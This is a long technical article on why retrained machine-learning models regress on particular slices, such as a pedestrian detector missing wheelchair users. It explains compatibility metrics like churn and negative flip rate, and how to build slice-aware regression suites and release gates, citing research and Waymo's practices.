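A network can also forget images it will see again a few minutes later. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) tracked every training image through ordinary training, in which the network sees the whole set many times. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network classified an image correctly at one showing and wrongly at the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only 31.3% of the images were learned and then never forgotten in any of five runs. On the simpler task of recognising handwritten digits, the figure was 91.7%.

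Chance plays little part in which images a network forgets. Toneva and colleagues found that the number of times a network forgot each image had a correlation of 89% between runs, and that the most forgotten images tended to be unusual or ambiguous examples of their class. They then divided some of the images into a hard set, which a network had forgotten at least once, and an easy set, which it had never forgotten, and trained on the two alternately. Training on the easy set caused heavy forgetting of the hard one, while training on the hard set caused only mild forgetting of the easy one.

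If the same holds for detectors, the images used to fix a weakness are the most important ones to keep in the training set. People in wheelchairs, for example, are rare and look unlike most pedestrians, so more images of ordinary pedestrians will do little to preserve a fix for detecting them.

The examples a network sees last also matter. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave small networks already trained on census data one more pass through the same data. By changing only the order, so that the final batches had a chosen mix of people, they could shift accuracy from one group to another with little effect on overall accuracy. So even a training set that contains every old image can produce a model that is more accurate on the kinds of examples it saw near the end.

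### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch on the old and new images together avoids the problem of training on one slice after another, but it may still leave the model's performance on the repaired slice largely to chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions, but developers can't use the ordinary test to choose between them.

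Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary images were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones. Accuracy also varied widely between copies of a larger network, pretrained on far more data, when they were tested on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

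An old failure can return by chance, without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a training recipe produces detectors whose recall on wheelchair users ranges from 77% to 86%, depending on the seed. The developers train one, measure 85%, and record the weakness as fixed. But the recipe doesn't reliably produce that recall, and the next retraining gives 78%. Training several models and releasing the best one makes such a relapse more likely, because the best score was probably partly due to luck.

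Keeping the same seed won't help. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. The network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of images had a similar effect, and adding new images to a training set changes far more than one batch.

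### How much of the variation is noise?

Jordan nevertheless considers most of this variation harmless. Across 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe, the best and worst differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy. To check whether the best networks were better in general, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images had a standard deviation of just 0.03 points, so they would make mistakes at nearly the same rate, though on different images.

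This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues, who also saw about as much variation on ordinary ImageNet images as randomly scattered errors would produce. Like them, Jordan found real differences on unfamiliar images. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.26 points for sketches of ImageNet objects, against 0.03 for ordinary photographs.

The disagreement matters most for small slices, and neither set of results settles it. Jordan derived a formula for the noise to expect when a yes-or-no classifier with error rate *e* faces *n* test images:

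variance between runs ≈ e / 2n

With an error rate of 20%, this gives a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 400. If this roughly holds for the 400 wheelchair users in the invented test set, retraining could easily move recall by two points without any real change in the detector. A fall of seven points would be hard to explain that way.

Jordan's finding that true accuracy barely varies applies to the whole distribution, so accuracy on individual slices could still vary substantially. In the first section's table, even a seven-point fall for wheelchair users barely moved the total, and an opposite change elsewhere could cancel it. Jordan also checked whether errors on different images tended to occur together, and only five of about 50 million pairs departed from independence by more than two percentage points. But this check was too coarse to detect even serious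 variation in a slice's accuracy. If true accuracy on a slice had a standard deviation of five points, pairs of images within it would depart from independence by only 0.25 points on average (0.05² = 0.0025).

Direct measurements on small groups suggest that some of the variation is real. In the census data that Ganesh and colleagues used, high-earning women were the rarest group, and the share whose predictions changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. For one of the darker skin types, with 798 test images, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). For a lighter type with 437 images, the variation was consistent with chance, and another type had too few images (109) to tell.

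The clearest recent figures come from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained speech model six times from identical starting weights, using different random seeds. The six versions' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on recordings similar to the training data, but spanned 4.68 points for Black speakers in a separate collection, the group for which the model performed worst. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Training on more than twice as much data, which was also more varied, reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it. Because the speakers came from a separate collection, the result combines a poorly served group with unfamiliar recordings, as the wheelchair slice in a driving dataset might.

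Results for detectors are rougher. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports five training runs of one detector. Scores for single diseases varied more between runs than the overall score did. The rarest disease in the test set varied most, and its best and worst scores differed by 15.5% of its average. It had only 117 test examples, so much of that gap may be the harmless kind of noise that Jordan described. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a pretrained detector using a handful of examples. The standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the score, though the scores were very low.

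### Fixes that the team loses

A repair also depends on files and decisions outside the model, and a later team may not know which of them matter. For example, a company might trim its training set to save computing time. Toneva and colleagues found that a network could do without a large share of the images it forgot least often during training, but that removing images at random soon lowered accuracy. A team that trims at random, or drops odd-looking images as probable mistakes, may remove the images of wheelchair users that an earlier team had worked to collect, and overall accuracy might hardly change.

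Redefining labels can do similar damage. For example, the original annotators may have marked wheelchair users as pedestrians, while a new contractor puts them in a separate class for mobility devices, or leaves them unmarked because the instructions mention only people on foot. The detector then learns from the new images that a person in a wheelchair is not a pedestrian, which contradicts the old images. Here, a change in the instructions causes the missing-label problem that Wu and colleagues studied.

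Other fixes are in the settings, such as extra weight for a slice's images, less severe cropping for some classes, or a lower confidence threshold. If someone later moves the project to a new training script with default settings, these fixes are lost even though the images and labels are kept. A threshold can stop working even if someone copies it over, because a retrained model may give the same pedestrian a different confidence score.

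A model can also appear to regress when only the evaluation program has changed. In the grape disease study, the same weights scored 84.5% with the evaluation program built into the training software and 83.6% with another standard program. If a team switches programs between model versions, it should rescore the old version with the new program before looking for a cause in the retraining.

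## How is compatibility between two model versions measured?

If developers run two versions of a detector on the same test images, every marked pedestrian falls into one of four groups. Both versions detect the person (K, for kept), only the old version does (L, lost), only the new version does (G, gained), or neither does (M, missed). *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same four groups to upgrades of document-search systems. With N for the total number of pedestrians, four common measures of compatibility are:

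churn = (L + G) / N

negative flip rate = L / N

backward trust compatibility = K / (K + L)

backward error compatibility = M / (M + L)

The table applies them to the invented update from the first section.

| Slice | K | L | G | M | Churn | Negative flip rate | Trust compatibility | Error compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,560 | 120 | 160 | 160 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 57.1% |
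| Dry night | 780 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 14.0% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| Rain | 515 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| Wheelchair users | 300 | 40 | 12 | 48 | 13.0% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 54.5% |
| All | 9,155 | 205 | 317 | 323 | 5.2% | 2.05% | 97.8% | 61.2% |

If a new model gains G detections and loses L in a slice of N people, recall changes by (G − L) / N. This change depends only on the difference between gains and losses, so in the rain slice it doesn't show the 25 new misses, which are 4.2% of the people there.

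### What each measure leaves out

Churn is the oldest of the four. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined it as the expected share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Its advantage is that it needs no labels, so developers can run both versions on a huge collection of inputs and pay people to label only the cases where the versions disagree. For a pedestrian detector, this is far cheaper than marking every person in months of recorded driving, but it never flags pedestrians whom both versions miss.

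Churn doesn't show whether a change was for the better. In the table, it is almost the same at night (14%) as for wheelchair users (13%), but the new model gained six people for each one it lost at night, and lost more than three for each one it gained among wheelchair users. The size of an improvement doesn't determine churn either. Cormier and colleagues give the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. Churn could be as low as 1%, if the new model only corrects old mistakes, or as high as 19%, if all its mistakes are new.

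The negative flip rate counts only the losses. *Positive-Congruent Training*, which introduced it, found that losses are common even when the model and training method stay the same. Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were losses, replacing one network with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no improvement in accuracy. Losses are also common when the new model is more accurate. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate by 4.4 points, but the negative flip rate was 4.9%, which is larger than the net improvement.

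For a given amount of churn, a smaller improvement means more negative flips, since

negative flip rate = (churn − gain in accuracy) / 2

when every change is between right and wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that pattern in language models. On one multiple-choice test, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and 10.3% of the answers were negative flips. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on another test raised accuracy by 8.3 points, with 3.1% negative flips.

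The rate is hard to compare between slices, because a model can't lose what it never had. If the old version detected only 5% of the people in some slice, the negative flip rate there could never exceed 5%, even if the new version lost every one of them. It also can't exceed the new version's error rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore offers a relative version, which divides the rate by the value it would have if the two versions made their mistakes independently:

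relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

In the invented update, the relative rate is 25% at night, 41% overall and 53% for wheelchair users. Values below 100% are normal because both versions tend to make errors on the same cases. For comparison, two ResNet-18 networks trained by the same recipe had a relative rate of 30%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports a relative rate of 43% on the original classes after new classes were added to an ImageNet model. The plain negative flip rate was 9.15%, although the error rate on those classes rose by less than three percentage points.

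Backward trust compatibility addresses the same difficulty by taking only the cases the old version got right and measuring the share that the new version also gets right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as the compatibility score, and *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gave it its present name. In the wheelchair slice, it is 300/340, so someone who relied on the old version's successes would lose nearly one in eight of them.

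Trust compatibility can be high even when all of the new version's mistakes are new. Suppose a new detector misses ten of the 10,000 pedestrians, and the old one detected all ten. Trust compatibility is 99.9%, but any safeguard that developers built around the old version's mistakes is now useless. Srivastava and colleagues pointed out this problem and added backward error compatibility, the share of the new version's mistakes that the old version also made, which is zero in this example.

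Error compatibility is misleading on its own because fixing old mistakes lowers it. If the new version also detected the 48 wheelchair users that both versions missed, recall would rise from 78% to 90%, but error compatibility would fall from 54.5% to zero. Error compatibility is only slightly higher for the dry-day slice than for the wheelchair slice, even though recall rose in one and fell in the other.

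### How retraining and noisy data affect compatibility

Srivastava and colleagues first retrained a simple credit-risk model on identical data, changing only the random seed. Over 25 pairs of models, average accuracy was 70.5%, trust compatibility was 94.5% and error compatibility was 78.3%. More than a fifth of the second model's mistakes were therefore ones the first model had not made.

The lost cases differed from pair to pair, but they seemed to come from a limited pool. As the researchers compared more pairs, the number of records that flipped at least once rose quickly, then levelled off at about 800, or 40% of the test set. These tended to be records that the model had repeatedly learned and forgotten during training. A detector's random flips may likewise be most common among unusual pedestrians, because Toneva and colleagues' results suggest it would forget them most often.

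They then added data with labeling mistakes concentrated in particular classes, as might happen when a company replaces a small, carefully checked training set with a larger and cheaper one. In one experiment, the training set for a model that reads printed characters grew from about 5,000 clean images to about 25,000, with 25% of the labels for some lookalike characters swapped. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, whose labels the researchers had not changed.

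Srivastava and colleagues imagined a fraud filter that relies on this model to check receipts for fake company names, such as "Nlke" spelled with a lower-case L. They calculated that the chance of misreading at least one character in that name would rise from 55% to 86% after the update. This assumes that mistakes on different characters are independent, but such a large fall in accuracy on single characters would damage the filter even if they weren't.

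Their experiment with film reviews suggests that reading through the cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong could reveal a regression in a slice nobody had thought to test. The model had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the added data contained wrong labels only for comedies. When between 40% and 47% of those labels were wrong, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies, so tracking accuracy by class would have missed the regression. At the upper end of that range, comedies made up 59.5% of the newly misclassified reviews, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. The test set had only 400 reviews, so the exact share is uncertain.

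A developer can do the same with a pedestrian detector by looking at the images of all 205 lost pedestrians. Forty of them, or about 20%, use wheelchairs, while wheelchair users make up only 4% of the pedestrians overall.

### People who had learned when to trust the old version

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a more accurate model can make its users do worse. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser predicted whether objects were defective. For each object, workers could accept the AI's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned them nothing.

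Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn which cases Marvin got wrong. For some workers, these might be blue squares.

Halfway through the 150-round game, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the rule describing Marvin's mistakes stayed the same. For another, the new version made mistakes on only some of the kinds of objects the old one got wrong, such as small blue squares. For the third, it made mistakes on objects where workers had learned to trust Marvin.

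Compatible updates raised the workers' earnings, but the incompatible update left them worse off than if they had kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Their earnings dropped after that update and later levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

The harm could be large because accepting a wrong answer costs the worker 16 cents, while accepting a right one earns 4. A worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin went wrong would accept 80% of its answers and earn 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose the new Marvin's mistakes, on 15% of the objects, were all on objects where this worker still trusted it. The worker would then accept right answers on 65% of the objects and wrong answers on 15%, and average earnings would fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

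The game was artificial, with simple rules and feedback after every decision. That probably made relearning easier than it would be for a driver supervising a partly automated car, one of the situations Bansal and colleagues had in mind. Such a driver may not find out that the car no longer brakes for wheelchair users until it fails to brake for one.

They also measured compatibility on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Each first model learned from 200 examples and each second model from 5,000. In the most extreme case, the second model of hospital deaths was clearly better than the first at ranking patients by risk, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. A 25-fold increase in data is a bigger change than most retraining, so these results show how bad compatibility can get rather than what is typical.

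### Counting flips for a detector

All of these results come from models that give one answer per input. A detector can draw any number of boxes on an image, so developers have to decide what to compare before they can count flips.

Comparing detectors by whole images is too coarse. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) describe an image with three objects. Two detectors both find the first object, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. If one mistake makes the whole image count as wrong, both detectors fail and look the same. Nagao and Machida therefore count individual objects, using one measure for the share that at least one detector handles correctly (2/3 in this example) and another for the share that all detectors handle correctly (1/3).

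These measures were designed for combining several detectors in one car and were tested in a driving simulator. But if the two detectors are an old and a new version of a model, the difference between the measures is churn, the share of objects that exactly one version gets right. It doesn't show which version was right. It is also averaged over images, so a person alone on a street counts as much as a crowd of thirty in another image.

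To tell losses from gains, developers can match each version's boxes to the marked pedestrians separately, using the same rule, and then compare which pedestrians each version found. In crowds, a slight shift in one box may pair it with a neighbouring pedestrian, which adds one loss and one gain even though the detector has barely changed.

The thresholds also create flips. If the rule requires an overlap of 0.5, a detection becomes a miss when its overlap falls from 0.51 to 0.49, or when its confidence score falls just below the cut-off. Counting every drop in overlap or confidence as a flip would be worse. *MUSCLE* found very large numbers of negative flips in text summaries, where the score is continuous and so even small drops count. A sensible compromise is to count flips at the thresholds each version will use on the road, then repeat the count at nearby values to see which flips remain.

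A new false alarm is also a negative flip, for example when the new version detects a lamp post as a pedestrian and the old one did not. False alarms have to be counted separately because there is no natural total to divide by, since an image contains an unlimited number of places where a detector could correctly report nothing. Developers can instead report new false alarms per image or per kilometre driven. They also have to match false boxes between the two versions, or a false alarm that both share would be counted as one removed and another added.

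Video adds a further complication, because a detector can change its answer from one frame to the next without any retraining. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, show two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart. In one, a detector finds a man and misses a woman, and in the other it does the reverse. They measured this with a consistency score:

consistency = (objects in both frames − objects detected in only one of them) / objects in both frames

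The calculation requires labels that identify each person from frame to frame. On videos from the Multiple Object Tracking Challenge, a public benchmark, the consistency of several standard detectors ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. Applied to two versions' results on one frame, instead of one version's results on two frames, the same formula gives one minus churn. By this measure, the invented update's churn of 5.2% is no larger than the flicker of many unchanged detectors.

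Flicker can inflate a flip count considerably. Suppose two versions each detect a certain pedestrian in 90% of frames, and their misses are independent. In any single frame, there is a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance that the old version detects the person and the new one doesn't, even though the two are equally good. In practice, the chance would usually be lower because both versions find some of the same frames difficult.

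Counting by person over a whole sequence avoids this. Two suitable measures in *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on small-object detection, are the average length of an unbroken run of detections and the longest run of misses, both as a share of the time the object is present. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) also measures how much the boxes jitter around an object.

The longest run of missed frames can matter more than recall. If a person is visible for 100 frames, and the old version misses every tenth frame while the new one misses ten in a row, both have 90% recall. But at 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover less than half a metre during each of the old version's gaps and more than four metres during the new version's. A developer could define a negative flip as a person whose longest gap was acceptably short under the old version and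 is too long under the new one.

Detectors of similar quality can disagree when detecting people. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) created sets of nearly equivalent models by randomly switching off parts of a network. With the YOLOv3 detector, the models disagreed on 30% to 50% of the boxes around people in a standard photo collection. That figure covers disagreement within a whole set of models, so it doesn't estimate churn between two versions.

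### Do flips matter if total errors fall?

The new detector in the example misses 528 pedestrians, down from 640. Someone could fairly object that only the 112 fewer misses matter. *Positive-Congruent Training* uses the example of software that manages a photo collection, where the owner sees the same pictures again and notices each new mistake. A street scene, however, never repeats exactly, and it makes no difference to a pedestrian stepping into the road which version of the detector would have seen them.

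The objection is right if all misses are equally dangerous and evenly spread, and neither people nor other software depend on the old version's pattern of mistakes. Bansal's game shows what happens when people do depend on it. Software can depend on it too. For example, a car's tracking program might keep a pedestrian in memory for three frames after the last detection, because the old detector rarely missed more than three in a row. A new detector with fewer but longer gaps would make the tracker drop people it used to keep. *Positive-Congruent Training* gives this risk of breaking the surrounding system as the reason companies seldom update such models.

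Misses also differ in severity. Nagao and Machida mention several detection measures that account for an object's distance and the risk of collision. In the example, the new version gained 317 people and lost 205, so it would increase the total danger if the people it lost were, on average, in more than about 1.5 times as much danger as the people it gained. That could happen if it mostly gained distant people on the sidewalk and mostly lost people crossing in front of the car.

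Wheelchair users would be worse off even if every miss were equally dangerous, because they account for 40 of the 205 losses and only 12 of the 317 gains. Recall for wheelchair users also shows this harm, but only if someone thinks to measure it separately. Checking the list of losses can reveal the harm even if nobody has done so.

The 120 losses on dry days are not a reason to keep the old version if they have nothing in common, are no more serious than the 160 gains, and would mostly involve different people if the developers trained the model again. Srivastava and colleagues accept that greater accuracy can be worth some incompatibility when the stakes are low, and note that a test set may contain cases that rarely occur in use. Some flips aren't real mistakes, because the old version may only have agreed with a wrong label. Losses also don't damage trust if supervising drivers never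 relied on the model in those conditions. For example, drivers who have always taken over in the rain were not counting on it to detect the 25 people lost in that slice.

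## How is a slice-aware regression suite built and used?

Reading through the cases that the previous version got right and the new version gets wrong can reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Developers also need to check the slices they already know about every time they retrain. For this they use a regression suite, which is a maintained set of tests organised by slice.

### Choosing the slices

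Developers choose some slices by anticipating what could go wrong. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes how engineers at the driverless-taxi company list the skills a car needs in its intended conditions, and add situations from crash databases, driving research and their own road tests. For a pedestrian detector, the same exercise might produce slices for wheelchair users, children and people half hidden by parked cars, each by day and by night. Ten kinds of pedestrian in ten conditions make 100 slices, many with almost no examples, so developers have to pick the ones where a miss would be most dangerous.

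Other slices come from past failures. A failure is a single event, so developers have to decide which group of cases it represents. If a detector misses a woman pushing herself backwards in a wheelchair, the slice could be all wheelchair users, or only those facing away from their direction of travel. The narrower slice fits the failure better, but it is harder to find enough examples for it. Developers can test both, because slices may overlap.

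Neither approach finds a slice that nobody has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how serious it can be to miss one, using a network that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The network scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

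The network was worst at finding collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients. An update that got better at spotting drains and worse at spotting untreated collapsed lungs could have passed a suite with a single "collapsed lung" slice.

A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed patients had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to find it automatically by clustering the X-rays by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung X-rays in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint. The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where surgical hardware appeared in almost the same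 share of images in both clusters (29% and 26%).

One reason to expect such failures is that training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with its task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. The features may therefore not contain what separates the slice from everything else.

Developers can also list subgroups in advance and have an expert label them. On hip X-rays, this showed that a network found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. But experts can only list subgroups they know about, and developers may be tempted to use whatever information is already on file. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures in medical imaging don't always fall into subgroups which that information can identify. Similarly, a car can automatically record the time and place of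 every image, which makes night scenes easy to find, but someone has to look at the images to find wheelchair users.

### Writing a rule for each slice

A slice needs a written membership rule that different people can apply years apart with the same result. "Night" could mean that the sun is more than six degrees below the horizon, or that the image is darker than some level. Under the second rule, a new camera could change whether the same street counts as night. A rule for wheelchair users should cover people being pushed, people on mobility scooters, and people mostly hidden behind a car.

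The rule that defines a slice should depend on the scene, not on the model's output. If the slice were "pedestrians the detector detects with low confidence", it would contain different pedestrians for each model version, and comparing recall between versions would mean little.

Software can store these rules so that developers can rerun them. *Robustness Gym* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models, has reusable pieces of code called SliceBuilders, which can select a subpopulation or create a slice by altering examples or generating inputs meant to fool the model. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets users define slices on screen, see the model's score on each, and turn a slice into a test. In its toy example, a model that tells cats from dogs does worse on dogs with pointy ears, so the user adds a test that accuracy on that slice must exceed 70%.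 A fixed minimum like this would not catch a fall from 90% to 71%, so a regression suite also has to compare each version of the model with the previous one.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets of a test set and keeping the information that identifies them.

Labels can change, so each set of labels needs a version number. Suppose annotators used to draw a box around only the person in a wheelchair and now include the chair. If the person fills less than half of the new box, a detector that still outlines only the person will have an overlap below the usual threshold of 0.5, and a detection will become a miss even though the model hasn't changed. Whenever developers correct labels or reword a labeling rule, they should score the old model again on the new version.

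### Collecting independent examples

Developers should count the people or encounters in a slice, not the frames. If the 400 instances of wheelchair users in the invented test set are different people on different streets, one unusual person hardly affects recall. But if they come from 20 people filmed for 20 frames each, a detector that misses one of them in every frame loses five points of recall.

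Dividing data between training and testing requires the same care. If neighbouring frames of one video are in both sets, the model can pass the test by recognising a scene it has trained on. Brain and heart scans have the same problem, because one patient supplies many similar images. According to *More slices, less truth*, studies that pick test images at random usually report accuracy above 95%, while those that keep test patients out of the training data report 60% to 90%. The gap is large, though the studies also differ in other ways.

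Deleting duplicate files is not enough to keep training data out of the regression suite. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* explains that the usual check finds only identical files, so it misses neighbouring images from one scan, recompressed copies, and other images of the same patient. For driving data, it is safer to assign each whole drive permanently to either training or the regression suite before anyone looks for training examples in it. Routes driven every day need more separation, since two drives can pass the same parked cars.

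Repairs make this separation harder to maintain, because the images that reveal a weakness are also the best ones for fixing it. If the fleet records 60 encounters in which the detector missed a wheelchair user, the developers might train on 40 and keep 20 for the suite. If they train on all 60, a perfect score on those encounters shows only that the network has learned them. Artificial images can also make test scores misleading. A detector trained on daytime scenes darkened by software may do well on test scenes darkened by the same software, but less well on real night scenes.

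### Old failures, fresh samples and altered scenes

A suite needs several kinds of test data because each kind measures something different. A frozen set of past failures shows whether an old problem has come back. It can't show how often the detector fails on the road, because developers chose the cases for their difficulty. Once a version passes every case, the set can still reveal regressions but not further improvement.

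A fresh random sample of recent driving shows how the model performs on current streets, with new vehicles, clothing and road layouts, and how common each slice is. But it contains few rare cases. If one pedestrian in 250 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 10,000 pedestrians will include about 40 wheelchair users. Developers have to search for more, and they shouldn't rely on the current detector to find them, because it will not return the people it misses. Larger networks that are too slow to run in a car, other sensors and human reviewers can help.

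Simulated or altered scenes let developers change one thing at a time. They could turn 200 daytime encounters with wheelchair users into night scenes and measure how much darkness alone affects recall. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using text prompts to change the weather and time of day in real scenes. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) shows a simulation that follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then continues with generated camera and lidar images. Such scenes become more useful as driving systems improve because, as Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page notes, failures become harder to find on the road and to reproduce.

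However, a simulator's errors can hide danger. *ReSim* (2025) reports that earlier driving simulators, which learned only from expert driving, kept producing safe but inaccurate futures. A good result in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on recorded images, and a bad result is a reason to look for real examples.

### Turning the results into a decision

A release gate is the rule that turns test results into a decision to release or reject a version, and the choice of rule can change that decision. Suppose candidate A is the update from the first section, which gained ten points at night and lost seven among wheelchair users. Candidate B has the same gains by day and at night and no loss among wheelchair users, but it detects three fewer of the 600 people in rain.

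| Release gate | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall must not fall | Release (+1.12 points) | Release (+1.37 points) |
| No slice may fall | Reject | Reject |
| No slice may fall by more than 2 points | Reject | Release |
| Weighted sum, a missed wheelchair user counts 3 times | Release (+0.56) | Release (+1.37) |
| Weighted sum, a missed wheelchair user counts 6 times | Reject (−0.28) | Release (+1.37) |

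The weighted sum follows a common way of estimating risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds up the results. With recall as a rough stand-in for crash probability, and *w* for how much worse it is to miss a wheelchair user than anyone else, candidate A scores

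0.80 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 + *w* × 0.04 × (−7) = 1.40 − 0.28*w*

The score is positive if *w* is below 5. But wheelchair users may make up 4% of the test set only because the developers deliberately collected examples of them. If the score instead used their share of the pedestrians a car encounters, and that share were 0.4%, *w* would have to exceed about 52 for the gate to reject the update. A weighted sum therefore gives a rare group little protection unless its weight is very high.

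The main argument for vetoes is that driverless cars shouldn't shift risk onto a recognisable group, especially a vulnerable one such as people with restricted mobility. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this argument in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, where they imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They argue that the public would be unlikely to accept this. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm even if total harm falls.

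Their argument mostly compares driverless cars with human drivers, and the choice of comparison matters. Candidate A may be worse for wheelchair users than the old version but still better than a human driver. Someone who accepts the argument could then release it without contradicting themselves. But the company already has a version that detects more wheelchair users, and it would be choosing to take that protection away.

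Strict vetoes also have drawbacks. Rejecting candidate B over three people in the rain means keeping a detector that misses 100 more of the 1,000 people at night. Chance would also trigger many of the vetoes. If a retrained version is really no better or worse on any slice, measured recall on each is about as likely to fall as to rise, so at least one of four separate slices will fall about 15 times in 16. With 50 slices, almost no retrained version would pass. Strict vetoes also give a team under pressure a reason not to add slices, since each new slice makes a veto more likely.

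The best of these gates is a non-inferiority margin for each slice, provided that developers set it before they see the results. The margin is the largest loss allowed on that slice. It should be small where a miss is most dangerous, but the slice must contain enough examples to measure a loss that small. Small losses can still add up over several releases, so developers should compare each candidate with the best version released so far as well as the latest.

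### How Waymo decides

Waymo requires a readiness decision for every software upgrade. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria behind that decision, which cover the whole driving system and not just perception. For one criterion, Waymo runs the candidate software through simulated conflicts caused by other road users and compares its behavior with a benchmark for how a driver should behave. Waymo's internal benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Each scenario counts for or against the candidate, and each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

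This works like a floor for each slice, so a good score in one group can't make up for a bad score in another. Within a group, though, gains and losses offset each other. A group could also get worse from one release to the next and still pass, because the comparison is with a benchmark driver. A separate criterion partly covers this by checking whether the predicted collision rate has risen since earlier releases.

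Another criterion covers vulnerable road users, whom the paper lists as pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Wheelchair users presumably count as pedestrians, so Waymo would have to divide that category further to detect a regression like candidate A's. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the criteria are.

Committees weigh all 12 criteria together against targets they set beforehand. No criterion automatically overrides the others, though a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. Waymo may also approve a new version with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the mileage in a particular city, or installing it on only a few cars at first. These limits reduce the harm from an undetected regression. When developers already know a slice is worse, only restricting the driving conditions helps much,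 and this doesn't work for every slice because a car can't avoid streets where someone might be using a wheelchair.

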